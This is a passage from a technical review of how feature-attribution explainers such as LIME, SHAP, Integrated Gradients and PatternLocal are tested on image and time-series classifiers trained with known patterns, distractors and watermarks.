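They also checked whether an explainer that predicts the model's output well gives the right contributions. The rank correlation between prediction accuracy and contribution accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across datasets, with only four or five explainers to rank each time. This weakens the advice of Ribeiro and colleagues to show users how well the surrogate fits, because a surrogate can fit well and still use the wrong features, though a poor fit is a good reason for doubt. The paper attributes the failures to the assumptions that features are independent and that the model is nearly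 linear around the input, and to settings that depend on the model and are hard to choose without already knowing the model.

### What hand-set weights leave out

A hand-built network can be as large as a trained one but work differently. One of the AttributionLab networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image classifier. But it recognises a colour only by an exact match, while a trained network would probably also respond to similar colours and spread the computation across many overlapping units. Zhang and colleagues therefore use their test only to reject methods. One failure is enough to refute a claim that a method works on any model of a certain kind, but a pass is little evidence that the method will work on another model.

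XAI-Units provides direct evidence that results can change after training. In the conflict test, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained one, although the trained network was less accurate. Lee and colleagues suspect that training distributes the cancellation over several neurons, so that the slopes no longer vanish all at once. Linear LIME's error rose from 0.179 to 0.253, so the two methods were practically tied on the hand-built network, but Integrated Gradients was clearly better on the trained one.

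Saturation also depends partly on the designer's choices. Hao set the constant in the gates of the a-versus-b network to 50, which makes them open or shut almost completely. Relevance propagation then gave zero relevance to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. When Hao lowered the constant to 7, the network still classified every test string correctly, but only 22% of these stretches received zero relevance.

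It would help to know which designs training tends to produce. Hao cites earlier work showing that LSTMs naturally learn to use memory cells as counters, so the counting network is the more realistic of the two subsequence networks. It was also the easier one to explain. The two a's in aacb are perhaps the closest these tests come to a soft rule with several interchangeable clues. Methods that remove one clue at a time assigned almost no importance to either a.

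### The width of LIME's neighbourhood

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the explainer. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features from a known decision tree. The tree uses the first three features to split the data into six regions, and a different set of three features determines the class in each region. The researchers trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, both of which combine many decision trees, on these data. They then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and recorded the three features it selected each time.

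With the default width of its sampling distribution, LIME mostly selected the features used to split the data. In several regions, these outweighed the features that decided the class locally. For a point in one such region, the researchers reduced the width to a tenth. LIME then picked out the correct features, numbers 5 to 7, for the random forest. For the boosted model, it recovered much of their signal but still often selected feature 0, which the tree uses for splitting.

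A simple rule shows why width matters. The model's output is $x_1$ when $x_0<0.5$ and $1+x_2$ otherwise, and the point to be explained has $x_0=0.4$ and $x_1=x_2$. Only $x_1$ affects the output near this point. Features spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.289, and noise of that size puts 36% of the altered copies on the other side of the split. Continuous LIME then gives the following scores.

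| Noise | $x_0$ (splits the data) | $x_1$ (decides locally) | $x_2$ (decides across the split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.289 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.029 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Neither row is wrong, because the first describes a region that contains the split and the second describes one branch. But a user who asks for a local explanation with the default width gets the first row, whose top feature could change slightly without affecting the output.

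The 2019 experiment has two weaknesses as a test of correctness. Its correct answers come from the tree that generated the data, but the models being explained were trained and may have learned the regions imperfectly. The published labelling rule also can't be complete. It assigns class 1 whenever the sum of the active features is at least zero, which is always true for features between 0 and 1, so the program must have used some shift or threshold that the paper doesn't give.

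Because LIME samples at random, its explanation can also change from run to run. Zhang and colleagues saw this on the synthetic data and in some text classification tasks. For one newsgroup message about cryptography, all 100 runs selected the same three informative words, but the words selected for another message were uninformative. They considered LIME trustworthy on data about criminal reoffending because it selected nearly the same features in every run and for both defendants they examined. Their own synthetic results cast doubt on treating agreement between defendants as evidence of trustworthiness. When different regions have different decisive features, an explainer that returns the same features everywhere may be using too wide a neighbourhood.

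If the neighbourhood's width shrinks tenfold while the scatter around the fitted line stays the same, the standard error of each coefficient grows tenfold, and restoring the original precision takes a hundred times as many model evaluations. Tree-based models also change their output in steps, so a neighbourhood that is too small may contain no step, in which case every feature scores zero.

### Moving and reweighting the neighbourhood

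Laugel and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper on defining locality that choosing the right width isn't enough, because the neighbourhood may be centred in the wrong place. They proposed sampling around a relevant nearby point on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, instead of around the input.

In the eight-slot signal, suppose the class is positive if the sum at either position exceeds 3.4, and that A sums to 4 and B to 3. With noise of 0.05 per slot around the signal, practically every copy stays positive and LIME has nothing to fit. Lowering each slot in A by 0.15 gives the nearest boundary point. Around that point, about half of the copies change class, all because of A, since B would have to rise by four standard deviations to cross the threshold. The explanation therefore gives weight to A, the pattern, and not to B, the distractor. With noise of 0.2, though, B crosses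 the threshold in 16% of copies and the explanation gives it some weight again, so the noise width still has to suit the model. The method also has to search for the boundary, and the resulting explanation describes a point other than the one the user asked about.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2021) introduces Neighbourhood SHAP, which makes a similar change to SHAP by giving more weight to background examples that resemble the input. For the sum of the two positions with coin-flip background signals, we can work out the scores by hand if each background signal has weight $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D^2$ is the number of slots in which it differs from the input.

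| Neighbourhood | Each slot in A | B1, B2, B3 | B4 | Effective size of 1,000 background signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.234 | 0.057 | −0.234 | 1,000 |
| $\sigma^2=1$ | 0.179 | 0.025 | −0.179 | 213 |
| $\sigma^2=0.5$ | 0.100 | 0.006 | −0.100 | 26 |

Narrowing the neighbourhood lowers the credit given to B's three pulses from about a quarter of A's to 6%. It also shrinks all the scores, because SHAP scores add up to the difference between this output and the neighbours' average output, and close neighbours have similar outputs. B4, the distractor's empty slot, keeps the same magnitude as A's slots at every width, so narrowing doesn't reduce its credit relative to A's. The main drawback, shown in the last column, is that most background signals get so little weight that they hardly count, which makes the estimates noisy unless the background dataset is very large.

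ABLE (adversarially bracketed local explanation), which Khadka and colleagues proposed in 2025, also works at the decision boundary. It starts from slightly noisy copies of the input and makes a small targeted change to each copy that flips the predicted class, then a second change that flips it back. The two resulting points lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear model to many such pairs. For the eight-slot signal with small noise, the smallest changes lower and then restore A, so the explanation should leave out B.

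ABLE needs two searches for every noisy copy, while LIME needs one model evaluation. LIME can explain any model that returns an output, but ABLE loses this ability if its searches follow gradients. Because ABLE separates classes, it gives no information about a feature that raises the model's confidence without bringing the prediction closer to a different class.

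## Tests on image classifiers trained with distractors

Most of the experiments below on trained image classifiers use the pattern's location as the ground truth. They cover LIME and several versions of SHAP, but none of the four main studies tested SmoothGrad.

### Two blobs that share a corner

In 2021, Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images of 8 by 8 pixels, which they made by adding together a signal, a distractor and noise. The signal has a blob in the upper left corner and another, of opposite sign, in the lower left. The distractor has blobs in the upper left and upper right, so it overlaps the signal only in the upper left. The noise is correlated between pixels, so pixels outside the blobs can act as suppressors too.

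For each of five signal strengths from 0 to 0.08, the researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images. They trained logistic regression on 800 images from each dataset and used the other 200 for validation and explanation. At the highest strength, the distractor and the noise each had a weight of 0.46, almost six times the signal's. The model still classified nearly every image correctly, because it could subtract much of the distractor and noise.

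The researchers ran LIME with a kernel width of 6, left the pixel values continuous and selected the pixels with the highest weights. For SHAP, they used the linear-model version that accounts for correlations between features, with 1,000 samples. The SHAP result therefore applies to conditional replacement, and independent replacement might have performed better or worse.

To grade a method, they took the absolute value of each score, averaged the maps over the validation images and compared the average with the two signal blobs. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel outside the blobs. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5. They also measured precision at a threshold that excludes 90% of the pixels outside the blobs, so that a method isn't penalised much for missing signal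 pixels the classifier may not have used.

| Method | Result for average maps with a medium or strong signal |
|---|---|
| Activation pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | best, almost perfect at 0.08 |
| Correlation of each pixel with the class | next best, but more variable |
| SHAP, relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance | median AUROC of about 0.6 |
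| Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that fixes the prediction | poor |

With no signal, every method performed at chance, as expected. The published scores for single images cover only methods designed for neural networks. Among these, the plain gradient came third, behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution and ahead of relevance propagation. SmoothGrad would have done as well as the gradient, because the two are equal on a linear model.

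A simplified version with one reading per corner suggests why the gradient does better than methods that use more information about the image. In this version, the class signal has a strength of 0.3, the distractor has a variance of 1, and the independent noise in each reading has a variance of 0.1. The best linear classifier then gets 88% of cases right. The table shows the sizes of three possible scores, with the largest weight and the largest covariance set to 1.

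| Score | Lower left (signal) | Upper left (both) | Upper right (distractor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Weight × standard deviation of the reading | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Covariance with the output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The weights rank both signal corners slightly above the distractor. Multiplying the weights by the size of the readings moves the distractor ahead of the lower left corner, because the distractor varies much more than the weak signal. Wilming and colleagues found this order in maps from permutation importance and relevance propagation, which both depend on the size of the readings as well as the weights. A version of LIME that standardises the features before fitting would have the same problem.

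LIME's low score may also be partly due to the limit on how many pixels it could mark. If 16 of the 64 pixels are correct and a method marks ten of those and no others, its AUROC is 0.81 because the other six correct pixels tie with the background. Wilming and colleagues found that sparse maps explained only part of the poor results for permutation importance and Anchors.

They then removed the lower left blob, so that the distractor completely covered the signal. In the simplified version, this lowers the share of weight on correct readings from 76% to 52%. In the experiment, precision fell substantially for the methods that already marked suppressors.

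The maps for individual images are harder to interpret. Even at high signal strength, LIME marked the right half of the example image, where nothing is related to the class. The paper is inconsistent about SHAP, which marked the right half according to a figure caption but not according to the main text. PatternNet and PatternAttribution marked the correct corners, but their maps barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain and closely matched each method's average map over all images. This is fine when the pattern stays in one place, but it would be a serious weakness if the decisive pixels changed from image to image.

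### Tetrominoes and non-linear rules

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested this in *XAI-TRIS* with larger images and several class rules. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two T- or L-shaped tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks.

| Problem | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left, added to the background | an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
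| Multiplicative | the same T, but it rescales the background | the same L, but it rescales the background |
| Moving shapes | a T anywhere, in any of four rotations | an L anywhere, in any of four rotations |
| Exclusive or | T and L both added or both subtracted | one added and the other subtracted |

The background was white noise, noise blurred over about ten pixels, or a photograph from ImageNet. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so a network can use a pixel just outside a shape to estimate and subtract the background inside it. Each of the 12 combinations of problem and background had 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all 12, and logistic regression on the linear problem. They chose signal strengths at which average test accuracy was at least 80%.

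The researchers compared sixteen explanation methods, including LIME, four versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. They also tested four baselines that did not use the model: random scores, the image's own pixel values, and the Sobel and Laplace filters, which detect edges. Besides mass accuracy and precision, they used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to be moved to match the correct pixels. Under this metric, a score just outside a shape counts as a smaller error than one across the image.

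No method was best in every setting. Most did worse on blurred noise than on white noise, especially when the shapes moved. With moving shapes or the exclusive-or rule on blurred noise, the Laplace filter scored better than nearly all the explanation methods on earth mover's distance and mass accuracy. But most explanation methods had higher precision than the baselines in most settings.

The Laplace filter succeeds because it responds to sharp changes in brightness. Its response falls with roughly the square of the width over which brightness changes. The shapes' edges were blurred by 1.5 pixels and the background by ten, so an equally large change in brightness produces a response about 44 times as strong at a shape's edge as in the background. The filter finds the shapes without any information about the network, so a high score on these images isn't enough to show that a method has explained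 anything.

LIME failed to produce meaningful maps in any of these settings but did better on 8 by 8 images, and Clark and colleagues suspected that image size was the problem. If every pixel is a separate part, LIME must estimate 4,096 coefficients for the larger images and 64 for the smaller ones, and ordinary regression needs at least as many altered copies as coefficients. Clark and colleagues used the software's default settings throughout, so LIME's failure on the larger images is weak evidence about distractors. The three SHAP versions that estimate Shapley values by sampling, by gradients and by DeepSHAP gave very similar results to one another.

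Signal strength confounds the comparison between backgrounds, because the researchers adjusted it to get accurate classifiers. In the linear problem it was 0.03 on white noise and 0.02 on blurred noise, and with moving shapes it was 0.575 and 0.375. Only the exclusive-or problem used the same strength, 0.1, for both. In the other problems, the lower scores on blurred noise could partly reflect a fainter pattern. A later experiment that held the strength constant, described below, supports the original interpretation.

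Some of the answer keys are also debatable. In the exclusive-or problem, no single pixel is associated with the class, so no pixel is important under Wilming and colleagues' definition. Clark and colleagues say their key agrees with that definition, but it does not. Their key is more sensible than the definition here, because the two shapes together determine the class completely.

With moving shapes, the T and the L both contain three blocks in a row and differ only in whether the fourth is attached at the middle or at an end. A network could recognise the three blocks and then check where the fourth one is. The key gives equal credit to all four blocks, so it can't show whether an explanation has found the difference between the classes. Mass accuracy at least doesn't penalise a method for marking only the fourth block. SMERF, another benchmark, deliberately requires more complex reasoning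 from the model, which makes the gap between the visible object and the decisive evidence more important.

In the linear problem, an image with an L has no T in the top left, and the key includes both places because the missing T is as informative as the L. If the classifier is linear with weights of equal size on the two shapes, and noise is ignored, SHAP with zero as the replacement value gives the L all the attribution, since replacing an empty corner with zero changes nothing. With replacements drawn from the dataset, where half of the images have a T, the two places get equally large scores. In some of the synthetic images in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, the absence of a feature determines the class, so a zero replacement can miss the evidence entirely. XAI-TRIS used zero for every method that needed a replacement value.

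With moving shapes on blurred noise, explanations were also considerably better for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one, although the two networks classified 100% and 99.5% of test images correctly. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem and, where the researchers could test them, on the exclusive-or problem, but they did poorly once the shapes moved, which confirms the weakness that the two-blob maps had suggested.

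### PatternLocal corrects a local surrogate

The activation pattern removes suppressors by multiplying a linear model's weights by the covariance of the data. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced as a remedy for non-linear models, applies the same idea to a local surrogate. It works as follows:

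1. Fit a linear surrogate with weights $w$ around the image, using LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method such as SmoothGrad.
2. Take real images from the training data and give each a weight $\Pi$ that shrinks with its distance from the image being explained.
3. Compute the surrogate's output, $\tilde y=w^\top x$, for each of these images.
4. Score each feature by how strongly it varies with this output across the weighted images.

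With a ridge penalty $\lambda$ to stabilise the estimate and all values centred, the scores are

$$a=\frac{\operatorname{cov}_\Pi(x,\tilde y)}{\operatorname{var}_\Pi(\tilde y)+\lambda}.$$

PatternLocal uses the surrogate's output rather than the true class, because using the true class would explain the task instead of the model. Features can be single pixels, super-pixels or a compressed representation of the image.

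Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with an exclusive-or problem that contains a suppressor. The three readings are

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d,$$

and the class depends on the sign of $s_1s_2$. The ideal model computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, whose gradient simplifies to $(s_2,\;s_1,\;s_1-s_2)$. When $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$, the suppressor $x_3$ gets a weight of 2, while the two informative readings get weights of size 1. Multiplying this gradient by the covariance of the data gives $x_3$ exactly zero and leaves the other two scores in the same proportion.

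The proof uses the covariance of the whole dataset, but PatternLocal computes the covariance within a neighbourhood. The two are nearly the same only if the neighbourhood is wide. The earlier two-sensor example, with $x_1=y+d$ and $x_2=d$, shows the effect of neighbourhood width. If $y$ and $d$ are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and a recording at distance $D$ has weight $e^{-D^2/(2\tau^2)}$, then without a ridge penalty the ratio of the suppressor's score to the other sensor's score is $-1/(1+\tau^2)$.

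| Width $\tau$ of the neighbourhood | Score of $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.10 |
| very wide | 0 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, the two sensors no longer vary together as they do in the full dataset, and PatternLocal returns the surrogate's original weights. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor, but the correction then relies on the whole dataset and only the surrogate's weights are still local. Nonetheless, the suppressor's score was close to zero in the published simulation of the exclusive-or example, which used 2,500 samples.

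Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS images with a fully connected network that was at least 90% accurate. It clearly outperformed the other methods on the exclusive-or problem and on moving shapes over white noise. On moving shapes over blurred noise, it did much better than the other explanation methods, but the two edge filters matched or beat it. They also fixed the signal strength at 0.2 in the exclusive-or problem and gradually replaced white noise with blurred noise. PatternLocal's scores stayed stable while those of all the other methods got worse, and its lead over LIME grew. This is the best evidence that correlated noise itself harms the explanations.

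But removing suppressors can't be the only reason for PatternLocal's lead. In the example maps, its advantage over other methods was clearest on white noise, which contains no suppressors of this kind. If the shapes always appear in the same places, their pixels vary together across the training images. Multiplying by the covariance would then strengthen the whole shape and average out errors in the surrogate's weights. This makes the map cleaner, but part of what it shows comes from other images in the dataset.

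The tuning also favoured PatternLocal. For each dataset, the researchers tried up to 200 combinations of parameter values per method and kept the one whose maps best matched the true masks on validation images. PatternLocal had four parameters to adjust, LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Someone explaining a real classifier has no true masks to tune against, so PatternLocal's gains would probably be smaller.

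A second test used brain scans of 128 by 128 pixels with three to five artificial lesions. The class depended on whether the lesions were compact or irregular in shape. The classifier was a convolutional network. LIME and PatternLocal scored super-pixels. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of attribution outside the lesions, first for full maps and then for maps that keep only scores above 0.9. Lower values are better for both measures.

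| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

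Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from slopes at random points between a reference and the image. For complete maps, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than all the gradient methods. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the high threshold more realistic, because people look mainly at the strongest scores. At that threshold, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, but 83% of its attribution fell outside the lesions, compared with about 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied enormously from scan to scan. PatternLocal's super-pixels also limited it, because their boundaries don't follow the lesions.

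PatternLocal needs representative training data near the image, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. It also needs a given feature to mean roughly the same thing in every image, which Gjølbye and colleagues expect to hold for standardised medical scans but not for ordinary photographs. Like the activation pattern, PatternLocal can give a high score to a feature that the model ignores.

### Watermarks and bright pixels

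In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues asked whether attribution scores depend mainly on what a network has learned or on what the test image looks like. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and added a translucent, light-coloured watermark to some. In one version of the training data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the class. In a balanced version, half of each class had it. A third version had no watermarks.

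The researchers trained convolutional networks on each version and then tested them on all three. The table gives the classification AUROC, multiplied by 100.

| Training data | Tested with watermark as a clue | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as a clue | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced watermarks | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

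The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 shows that the first group of networks relied on the watermark. If attribution scores reveal what a network has learned, they should be much higher on the watermark for this group than for the balanced group.

The researchers explained each test image with and without a watermark, using Gradient SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution and two variants of relevance propagation. For every method and every kind of training, the average pixel in the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. In a comparison of the networks that used the watermark as a clue with the balanced ones, the type of training accounted for only 2 to 3% of the variation in this ratio, while the presence of the watermark accounted for 61 to 70%. The watermark received the most importance in networks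 trained without watermarks.

Much of this happens with Gradient SHAP because the researchers used a black image, coded as zero, as its reference. Such methods multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from the reference, so brighter pixels tend to score higher. For example, the watermark raises a pixel of brightness 0.4 to about 0.8, which would double its score if the slope stayed the same.

The researchers checked this by reversing the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The photographs looked the same and the networks classified them about equally well, but the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP gave to the area. The same pixel's coded value falls from 0.6 to about 0.2, so its score should fall to a third. This is strong evidence that the scores depended on an arbitrary choice of code. It also means that a different reference might have changed the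 result, so the experiment is a weaker test of SHAP in general than of this common setting.

Deconvolution and one variant of relevance propagation gave the watermark extra importance under both codes. These methods seem to respond to sharp edges, or to whatever the edges activate in the network. Deconvolution passes a signal backwards through the network without multiplying it by the pixel values. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the pixel values either, so the brightness effect doesn't directly apply to it, but whether it would respond to the edges is an open question.

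A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. For networks trained on data where lightness was a clue, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the clue was removed. But every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter test images and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network was trained.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect conspicuous features of the test image, largely independent of the model. They have strong evidence that the scores reflect conspicuous features for the methods they tested, but their data do not establish that the scores are largely independent of the model. They used absolute values, so a watermark that pushed a network strongly towards "dog" could look the same as one that produced a mixture of positive and negative scores. The networks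 trained without watermarks also performed somewhat worse when watermarks appeared in the test images (87.1 against 89.8 on balanced data), which suggests that the watermark did affect their outputs. A high score for the watermark may therefore describe the network correctly, even though the watermark contains no information about the class.

The researchers acknowledge that training had a small but statistically significant effect, and that they didn't control the cats and dogs themselves, which may have received as much importance as the watermark or more. They also tested only one type of network in each experiment. Still, a user who saw a bright watermark in one of these maps could easily conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, even though the balanced networks produced nearly the same maps without having learned it.

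### Separating the explainer's errors from what the network learned

When an explainer gives a high score to a distractor in a trained network, the explainer may be wrong, or the network may really use the distractor. Knowing where the distractor is doesn't tell us which is true. In the two-blob experiment the answer is fairly clear, because the classifier is linear and we can inspect its weights. It did use the upper right corner, so the disagreement is about whether a suppressor deserves credit. In XAI-TRIS, the explanations of the fully connected network may be poorer because it learned to use more of the background, or because the methods work less well on that kind of network.

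The problem is easier to see in BlockMNIST, a dataset that places an uninformative block beside an informative one. If the informative block can appear in either position, the network has to check both. It could then respond almost only to the complete pattern and still have steeper slopes at the distractor, like the earlier model with a smooth threshold at 3.4. Such a network has learned the right rule, and the mistake is to read a local slope as a contribution to the output.

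Changing the distractor and measuring the output is therefore a useful check. If the output barely changes under several realistic replacements, a large score on the distractor doesn't describe its contribution. If the output changes a lot, the network uses the distractor, either as a shortcut or to subtract a disturbance. Experimenters can distinguish these uses by testing the network on data where the distractor is no longer linked to the class. The networks that used the watermark as a clue failed this test, and the balanced ones passed. The watermark study already has the image pairs for the first check, since every test photograph exists with and without the watermark. Comparing the change in output with the change in attribution for each pair would show how much of the high scores came from the networks.

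But the replacements have to be realistic, or they may trigger unusual behaviour, as black pixels did in Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network.

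## Tests on classifiers of synthetic time series

The studies below test trained classifiers of one-dimensional signals on patterns made of two segments, whole shapes that carry no information about the class, weak features among many irrelevant ones, or classes whose patterns differ only in length or strength. These designs are related to the near-complete distractor, but none puts a copy of the pattern with one part missing beside the complete pattern, so they can't confirm the scores calculated earlier for that case. Several also test methods that work in similar ways to LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP instead of those three.

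*On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) tests eight methods, including LIME and Gradient SHAP, on synthetic series. The series contain a shape of 20 readings that identifies the class, and some also contain shapes that look the same in every class. The paper checks whether a method's map over time and its map over frequency refer to different features, but it doesn't measure how much attribution falls on the uninformative shapes.

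*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) includes SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP in a comparison that uses random scores as the baseline. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *SHAPEX* that this comparison revealed limits in how well such methods capture which moments matter.

### Two segments that decide the class together

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SeqComb dataset and an explainer called TimeX. Each series in SeqComb has a noisy background and two separate segments that rise or fall. The combination determines the class, so a series with two rising segments belongs to a different class from one with a rising and a falling segment. The answer key marks both segments.

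*TimeX++* (2024), which presents a successor to TimeX, reports that the univariate version has 200 readings per series, four classes and 5,000 training series. The multivariate version has four channels. *TimeSAE* (2026) explains that the segments appear in different, randomly chosen channels, so the explainer has to find the right channel as well as the right time.

SeqComb tests whether an explainer finds both halves of a combination. If hiding either segment lowers the class score from 1 to 0, SHAP and the unweighted LIME used earlier both give each segment ½. A series with two rises is a near miss for a series with one rise and one fall, since they differ in only one part. Because the near miss is in a separate series, it can't attract attribution.

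TimeX is a surrogate too, but unlike LIME it trains one neural network for the whole dataset. One part of this network gives every reading a probability of being kept, which becomes the reading's attribution score. TimeX then draws a mask that keeps or hides each reading, and a copy of the original model's encoder, retrained on masked series, turns the result into an internal representation. Training makes the distances between these representations match the distances in the original model:

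$$\mathcal L=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(D(z_i,z_j)-D(z_i^E,z_j^E)\right)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the original model's representation of series $i$, $z_i^E$ is the copy's representation of the masked series, and $D$ measures how far apart two representations are. A similar term compares the predicted class probabilities.

The masks are all-or-nothing because partial masking can leave a pattern intact. Suppose a model finds the largest reading in a series. A reading of 10 kept at half strength becomes 5, which is still larger than a reading of 4 kept in full. The model still picks the first reading, although the mask ranks the second as more important.

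The copy has been retrained on masked series, so these are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But the explanation describes the copy, which may not use the same readings as the original model.

Queen and colleagues compared TimeX with Integrated Gradients and four other explainers, using a Transformer as the classifier. SGT + Grad takes the gradient of a model trained to have cleaner gradients, Dynamask learns a mask for each series, WinIT measures the effect of altering readings within a window of time, and CoRTX learns its explanations by contrasting examples. The table gives the areas under three curves (higher is better): precision against recall, precision against the score threshold, and recall against the score threshold.

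| Method | Univariate: precision-recall | Precision | Recall | Multivariate: precision-recall | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.576 | 0.816 | 0.287 | 0.330 | 0.748 | 0.258 |
| SGT + Grad | 0.573 | 0.783 | 0.214 | 0.489 | 0.497 | 0.429 |
| Dynamask | 0.442 | 0.878 | 0.103 | 0.314 | 0.548 | 0.195 |
| WinIT | 0.457 | 0.787 | 0.225 | 0.281 | 0.759 | 0.208 |
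| CoRTX | 0.564 | 0.824 | 0.175 | 0.363 | 0.563 | 0.346 |
| TimeX | 0.712 | 0.941 | 0.338 | 0.688 | 0.833 | 0.387 |

On the univariate data, all the methods have high precision and low recall. Most of what they mark strongly is correct, but they mark only part of the two segments. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold moves evenly across that range, the area under the recall curve is the average score of the correct readings. A method can therefore rank every correct reading above every wrong one and still have low recall, if it gives a few correct readings high scores and the rest low ones.

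Queen and colleagues consider recall less important here because the segments contain redundant information. This is reasonable, since a network can recognise a steady rise from a few of its readings. The answer key therefore includes more readings than the network needs.

Precision-recall scores are lower on the multivariate data than on the univariate data partly because a random ranking also scores lower there. If the two segments cover 40 readings, a random ranking scores about 0.20 on a univariate series and 0.05 on a series with four channels.

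### Rewarding what stands out

Huang and colleagues object that datasets such as SeqComb and FreqShapes, both made for TimeX, resemble tests of anomaly detection. They trace the designs to research on shortcuts, in which experimenters insert highly conspicuous features to see whether networks rely on them. An explainer could do well on such data by marking whatever looks unusual. In real recordings, the shape that determines the class may be no taller than its surroundings, as with some waves in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

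Their example is FreqShapes, where the inserted segments are much higher than the average reading. It is less clear how far the objection applies to SeqComb, where the direction of a segment matters. In LowVar, also made for TimeX, the decisive stretch is instead calmer than the noise around it, though that is also unusual in a noisy series. Integrated Gradients and TimeX both reached a precision-recall score of about 0.87 on LowVar, while Dynamask got 0.14 and WinIT 0.17.

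To test the objection, Huang and colleagues inserted short shapes called motifs into series of 800 readings. The class depends on the number of motifs in one pair of datasets and on their type in another. Each pair has one version with motifs as tall as the background wave and one with taller motifs. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, first for motifs of equal height and then for taller ones. CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

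| Method | Count, Transformer | Count, CNN | Type, CNN | Type, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.363 / 0.436 | 0.339 / 0.410 | 0.343 / 0.353 | 0.247 / 0.445 |
| Dynamask | 0.325 / 0.351 | 0.349 / 0.402 | 0.287 / 0.330 | 0.124 / 0.234 |
| TimeX | 0.369 / 0.444 | 0.261 / 0.311 | 0.141 / 0.232 | 0.201 / 0.187 |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 / 0.639 | 0.318 / 0.196 | 0.116 / 0.117 | 0.131 / 0.317 |
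| ShapeX | 0.641 / 0.811 | 0.620 / 0.810 | 0.695 / 0.679 | 0.603 / 0.670 |

Taller motifs raised the score in 17 of these 20 comparisons, as the objection predicts, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the classifier. For Integrated Gradients on motif types, the score almost doubled with the LSTM and hardly changed with the convolutional network. On motif counts with the Transformer, ShapeX's score rose by 0.17, more than twice the rise for Integrated Gradients, although Huang and colleagues describe ShapeX, their own explainer, as stable across all four datasets. A taller motif may be easier for the classifier to learn, so a higher score doesn't prove that an explainer was merely marking tall parts of the signal.

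When classes differ in their number of motifs, the same problem arises as with the empty slot B4 in the running example. Suppose each series in one class contains one motif and each series in the other contains two. Hiding the motif in a one-motif series leaves a series with none, which belongs to neither class. The absence of a second motif is also evidence for the one-motif class, but the answer key has no place to mark it.

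ShapeX finds its segments by learning shapelets, which are short characteristic shapes. It slides each shapelet along the series and treats the places that match closely as segments. It then computes Shapley values for the segments, so it is closely related to SHAP. On an ECG dataset whose answer key marks the sharp spikes of each heartbeat, ShapeX had a precision-recall score between 0.720 and 0.723 for three classifiers, while the score of Integrated Gradients varied from 0.418 to 0.504.

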